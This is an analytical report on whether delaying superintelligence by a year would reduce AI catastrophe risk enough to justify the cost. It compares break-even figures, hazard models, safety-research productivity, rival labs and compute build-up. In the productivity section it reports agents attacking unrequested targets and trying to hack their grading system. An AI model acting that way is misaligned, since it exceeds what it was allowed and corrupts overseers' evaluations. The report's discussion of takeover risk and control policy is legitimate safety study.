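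Another objection was that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked human extinction for a small chance of living forever. If they had, people today might not exist. Most people alive today would presumably not want their ancestors to have taken that gamble. A defender of the person-affecting view can reply that nobody is harmed by never being born, but this won't persuade anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable.

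In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström thinks developers should launch superintelligence only after a solid majority of the world's population has agreed to it. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. If he is right, a calculation based on life expectancy doesn't reflect what people alive today want. When a commenter raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient who makes their own decision may still want to know the odds, and that studying the consequences of a choice doesn't settle who should make it.

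Häggström also complains that Bostrom can argue for haste and then, when challenged, reply that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state in the paper that its analysis alone doesn't support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion, he said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth but thinks it may deserve some weight alongside others. Still, in the abstract he compares AI to necessary surgery without adding that the comparison leaves out everyone not yet born, so Häggström's complaint is understandable.

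Several commenters doubted that superintelligence is the only way to save people who would otherwise die. Medical research might slow aging without it, and freezing people's brains after death might let doctors revive them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would make longer delays better. Better medicine would help little with a one-year delay unless it arrived within that year. Brain preservation could help sooner, but Bostrom noted that hardly anyone chooses it.

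Superintelligence might also lengthen only some people's lives. If a tenth of the population received the new treatments and everyone else lived as long as they do now, the break-even at a 20% risk without discounting would fall from 0.54 to about 0.33 points. A delay would forfeit fewer years of life, but a catastrophe would also destroy fewer, which limits the fall. Other commenters feared that a small group might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that counts as worse than death, preventing it is worth more than Bostrom's model assumes, and a smaller reduction in risk would justify the delay.

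## Would a year of delay reduce the risk by that much?

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, most of the break-even reductions calculated so far lie between a tenth of a percentage point and about three points. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects slower development to reduce the risk by far more. In a worked example, it puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed and about 40% if regulators limit the risk that companies may take. Calculations below without a named source are this report's own.

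### Where the 35 points come from

The example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* covers the "takeoff", the period between an AI that automates coding and one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. In the example, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. In the alternative, outside assessors with employee-level access estimate how much risk each company is running, and the government makes every company stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. A company can move faster if it makes a convincing argument that its AI won't cause harm or escape control. The 40% is based on the assumption that the United States stays ahead of China throughout.

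The group says it is highly uncertain and gives these numbers "for the sake of example". They are judgments, and they are only roughly consistent with each other. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% after about 17 months, which is shorter than the full-speed takeoff. If the rules stretched the takeoff to 30 months, each company's risk would have to average less than 0.6% a month to keep the total from passing 40%.

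A regime of safety cases may also be hard to run. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the group's own blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Westover expects that assessors would rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let companies continue, and compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The 40% is therefore a guess that assumes the policy is run well, and at least one writer for the same group expects the policy to fail in practice.

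The exact size of the reduction hardly matters to anyone who accepts the 75% risk. At that level, the worked example's break-even under a time shift is about −0.9 percentage points, so a year's delay is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the risk at all. The question is harder for someone who starts from 10%.

### How safety work protects later models

Gan's model of an AI lab, the one in which a paused lab partly catches up because its computing power keeps growing, offers a way to carry the example over to lower risks. In the model, the danger at any moment is

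**monthly hazard = (h + k × speed) · e^(−S)**

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The term h is state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which adds up month by month. The term k × speed is step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It comes with each advance, however long the advance takes. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard for the current model and every later one, so if researchers develop a method for detecting deception this year, it still protects people from next year's systems.

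Hazards add up over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so 75% corresponds to a total of 1.386 and 40% to 0.511. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability from 75% to 40%, with the lab using its usual 5% of computing power for safety. For that to happen, each month of safety work has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year, 36% of the later hazard is left, or 0.493. The existing model adds 0.018 during the pause, for a total of 0.511.

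Gan thus assumes the 35-point fall rather than deriving it from the model. The AI Futures Project never said that a 12-month pause would have this effect. Its regime would also push companies towards safer designs and make them withdraw AI models that misbehave, which a pause alone would not do.

Still, the model shows what the same judgment about safety research implies at other starting risks. Gan notes that one group of forecasters put the chance of a takeover by 2100 at 25%, far below the AI Futures Project's figure, and that a lower starting risk scales all the hazards down. The table gives the risk that remains, by Gan's formula, if the lab pauses for a year at the start of the takeoff and then follows its original path.

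| What the lab does during the year | Risk 75% at full speed | Risk 25% | Risk 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its capability research into safety | 15% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Keeps its usual safety work | 40% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Uses all its computing power for customers | 57% | 16% | 6.2% |
| Learns nothing | 76% | 25.4% | 10.2% |

If the risk is 10%, a year of ordinary safety work lowers it by 6.2 percentage points. That is about 27 times the 0.23 points needed to break even in the worked example under a time shift. Even a lab that spends the year serving customers lowers the risk by almost 4 points, because Gan assumes that half of normal safety learning comes from things like watching models in use, which need no dedicated computing power. In the last row, the risk rises slightly because the existing model stays dangerous for an extra year and nobody gains anything from the wait.

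### How productive is safety research?

Every row in the table except the last depends on the 8.3%, and Gan says that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

Amodei thinks a year of delay would be much more productive now than in 2023. When people proposed a pause that year, he saw little point in it because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, or whether they pursue the goals their developers intend, would have revealed little. Today's models do misbehave in instructive ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" for safety researchers. He describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He fears that a more capable swarm with the same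 faults could take over much of the internet within 6–12 months.

A one-year delay might hardly matter if AI will soon do most of the safety research itself, and do it very fast. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that automated research would help a lot, since human researchers are scarce and slow. But he points out that the AIs would also need enough time at each stage to make the next stage safe.

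Others doubt that a year or two is anywhere near enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. He is responding to Amodei (2026), who writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and rejects the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with fixed odds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

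Some of this disagreement could come from different starting risks rather than different views about research. With Gan's 8.3% a month and ordinary safety work, a pause would take about four years to bring a 75% risk down to 5%, but about two and a half years to bring a 10% risk down to 1%. Lifland's complaint is also compatible with a large benefit from the first year. Cutting the risk from 75% to 40% in a year would still leave it very high, but the 35-point reduction would exceed every break-even value in this comparison.

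Regulators have a harder problem than people deciding whether a pause is worthwhile, because they have to promise results before they know how productive the research will be. Gan asks when regulators could guarantee both a monthly hazard of no more than about 1.6% for each of three companies and a delay of no more than 12 months. No policy can meet both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value. At 69%, one policy can. The lab spends a year only on safety, then follows its original development path, which by then needs an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and uses the rest for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, against 75% in the full-speed case, but customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

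A pause only has to remove a fraction of a percentage point of risk to break even, so it can do so with research far less productive than Gan's fitted value. Under a time shift, with a 10% starting risk and ordinary safety work, 4% of that productivity would be enough.

### Safety work that needs no delay

A delay should get credit only for risk that developers couldn't have removed without it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies labs that move computing power from customers to safety researchers without slowing capability research, so every new model arrives on its original date. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or roughly two months' worth.

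This policy spends most of the extra safety effort early and cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. In a variant where the full-speed risk is 25%, it cuts the risk to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research. They depend on the same fitted productivity as the pause results, so they are no better as evidence about the real world.

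But they do change the comparison. Suppose a lab would cut its risk from 25% to 14% in this way with or without a pause. A 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety work, would then lower the risk to about 6%. The pause would account for about 8 points of the reduction, instead of the 15 in the table above. That is still well above the worked example's break-evens at these risks, which are all below one point at a 2% discount rate. But the extra year would add much less if labs were already doing nearly everything useful they could, or if the main obstacle were money rather than time.

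### When slowing down adds to the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that staying longer at a dangerous level of technology adds to the total risk. Their argument applies to state hazard. Total step hazard doesn't depend on speed, because a slower lab still takes every step. Slowing down therefore raises the total risk unless people learn something useful in the extra time, or danger rises more than in proportion to speed.

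Gan estimates this for research that teaches nothing. One rule leaves capability research with only 7.7% of the lab's computing power, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule makes the lab do its research with models that are 21 months old. That slows progress mostly near the end of the takeoff, when the models in use are most dangerous, and raises the probability by 16.8 points.

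The timing of a pause matters for the same reason. Three quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario comes in the last three months of the takeoff. An early pause keeps the lab at a fairly safe model while researchers learn how to protect people from all the dangerous models that come later. By month 16, the current model is so dangerous, and so little of the takeoff remains, that a pause spent on ordinary safety work does more harm than good.

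The AI Futures Project takes the opposite view and wants most of the extra time late in the takeoff, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan tested this by letting the productivity of safety research triple over the takeoff. A 12-month pause with all research moved into safety still worked best when it started at the beginning. Waiting helped only when half of the early knowledge also became useless for later models. Starting in month 9 was then best, and cut the risk by 48 points instead of 45. A late pause can therefore be better, but in this model perfect timing adds little, and starting too late makes the pause much less effective.

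Gan also tested the policies under ten versions of how safety research might work. Moving research into safety during an early pause lowered the risk in all ten, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. Depending on the version, a cap on monthly hazard lowered the risk by as much as 74 points or raised it by as much as 24. All these changes are measured from the 75% risk, and the ranges cover only the possibilities Gan considered.

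### Rivals who keep going

The analysis above leaves out labs that would keep working during a pause. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. By that estimate, a one-year national pause would use up the whole lead.

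Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this with a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower gets 81% of its initial progress from copying the leader, so it slows down as it closes the gap. In the model, the cap on monthly hazard and the requirement to use old models for research both make the leader safer but the world less safe, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up and have very capable systems of its own. Gan assumes that the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. The inputs are again the AI Futures Project's judgments plus Gan's own assumptions.

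Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause, but would be 20% if a rival overtook the leader. If a pause lowers the leader's risk to 9%, it stops being worthwhile under a time shift once it creates a 7% chance that the rival overtakes. If it lowers the leader's risk to 3.8%, as in the table above, it remains worthwhile up to a 37% chance. These figures leave out any harm, other than the risk of catastrophe, from a different country taking the lead.

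A pause might also protect the American lead. American companies can't yet keep out a determined foreign government, which may steal whatever they build soon after they build it. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing down while rushing to improve security could leave the United States further ahead when superhuman systems arrive.

An agreement with China would remove much of the problem, but Gan finds that such agreements get harder to keep over time. Computing power continues to grow during a joint pause, so the time the follower would need to catch up by cheating falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. In Gan's example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for almost 19 months, which is long enough for a one-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months.

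### Computing power that piles up

The growth of computing power during a pause could also make AI progress after the pause more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines the AI Futures Project's proposal for an American-Chinese deal that would stop progress in AI software from about 2030 while companies keep building data centers. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power. The post uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take two weeks.

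A one-year delay would have a much smaller effect. At the growth rate in that plan, computing power rises about fivefold in a year, which by the same estimate makes the explosion about three times as fast. A transition that would have taken a year would then take about four months.

Whether faster progress after a pause is bad depends on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, a lab that pauses for a year at the start then gets through the takeoff in about 11 months instead of 18. People therefore spend less time with each dangerous model, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during the pause. A pause that begins after month 13 raises the probability. The benefit of an early pause disappears if doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard. Gan mentions this possibility but leaves it out of the calculation.

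According to the Forethought post, a pause could greatly increase the danger for someone who puts the starting risk at 10% because they expect a shortage of computing power to prevent an intelligence explosion. Chips could pile up during the pause and might then cause the explosion. Someone who thinks an explosion is nearly certain to kill everyone has less reason to worry about this, since they lose little if it goes faster. The post suggests limiting new hardware first and letting software advance slowly, although it notes that progress through more computing power is probably safer in other ways.

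### When a year's pause isn't a year's delay

Many of the measures under discussion would delay dangerous AI by much less than a year. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60–90 days before companies may use a new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version that Amodei has agreed to try would delay it by about four weeks if his company kept it up throughout the takeoff. Putting off one large training run by six weeks, while other research continued, would add a delay of two or three days.

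Delaying AI by a full year would require stronger measures. Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the computing power used to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They expect this to be "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to spend the year on a longer-lasting policy. On that view, a one-year delay is valuable mainly because it gives governments a chance to secure several more years.

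Developers also have to agree on what they are slowing down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic because he thinks uncertainty about alignment makes it essential to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight. But he points out that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore fail to slow a good deal of progress.

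On the other hand, a pause might last far longer than planned. The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that recent progress depends on heavy investment that would be hard to restart. In wolajacy's view, investors scare easily, so a pause would probably bring on an AI winter, a long period of little funding and slow progress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks it would be a blunder to stop and then resume in a worse position, but is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development as security and institutions catch up.

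In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds the fear of a permanent stop baffling, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters think. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

In the worked example, if a one-year pause turned into a ten-year delay, after which the boom arrived in full, the break-even at a 10% starting risk would rise from 0.23 to 2.5 percentage points. If the pause instead had a 5% chance of ending AI development permanently and otherwise lasted a year, the break-even would be 0.8 points, or 1.4 if the chance of a permanent end were 10%. Wolajacy's argument therefore deserves weight even from people who find an endless winter unlikely. But the risk reduction from Gan's fitted research would still exceed all three figures at this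 starting risk, and a decade would allow much more safety work than a year.

### How much risk people say a year should buy

Some people state a break-even directly, without modeling it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has said that a year of delay would need to remove 0.1% of existential risk. Others think it must remove more than 1%. If both figures mean percentage points of total risk, they differ by a factor of at least ten, which is small compared with the range of calculated break-evens.

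A rate of 0.1 points is close to the worked example's result under a time shift when the discount rate is between 0.5% and 1%. It also fits the view of someone who barely discounts the future but thinks humanity faces a danger, of about 0.1% a year, that a successful AI would end. It is roughly a million times the rate implied by Bostrom's 2003 argument about space settlement, so it allows for losses that a simple appeal to the long-run future leaves out. Grace's claim that the stakes of too much regulation are "minuscule" beside those of too little is a reason to accept a rate this low.

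There are several reasons to require a one-year delay to remove more than 1 percentage point of risk. Growth might stay slower forever, with a discount rate of 1% or less. AI might make people 20 times richer within a decade, and the delay might leave them permanently behind. The pause might well never end, as wolajacy fears. If only people alive today count, Bostrom's assumptions also give a higher threshold, about 2.2 points at a 10% risk without discounting, but using the real death rate reduces that to about 0.6 points.

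The next table shows how well safety research must work to meet each rate, starting from a 10% risk. It uses Gan's formula for a 12-month pause with ordinary safety work. The third column assumes everyone knows how productive the research is. In the last column, its productivity is either Gan's fitted value or zero.

| Risk the year must remove, percentage points | Where the figure comes from | Productivity needed, as a share of Gan's value | Chance needed that research works as in Gan's fit |
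|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Greenblatt | 3% | 5% |
| 0.23 | Time shift | 4% | 7% |
| 0.69 | Permanent level loss | 9% | 14% |
| 1 | The more demanding stated rate | 13% | 19% |
| 2.2 | Bostrom's assumptions, no discounting | 27% | 37% |
| 4.7 | Growth slower for ever, almost no discounting | 67% | 77% |

Greenblatt's rate and the more demanding one would therefore lead to different decisions only if safety research is much less productive than the AI Futures Project's example implies. Someone who requires a full percentage point of risk reduction could still favor the pause if they thought the example had about a one-in-five chance of being right about safety research, provided that rivals, accumulated chips or a long AI winter didn't cancel the gain.
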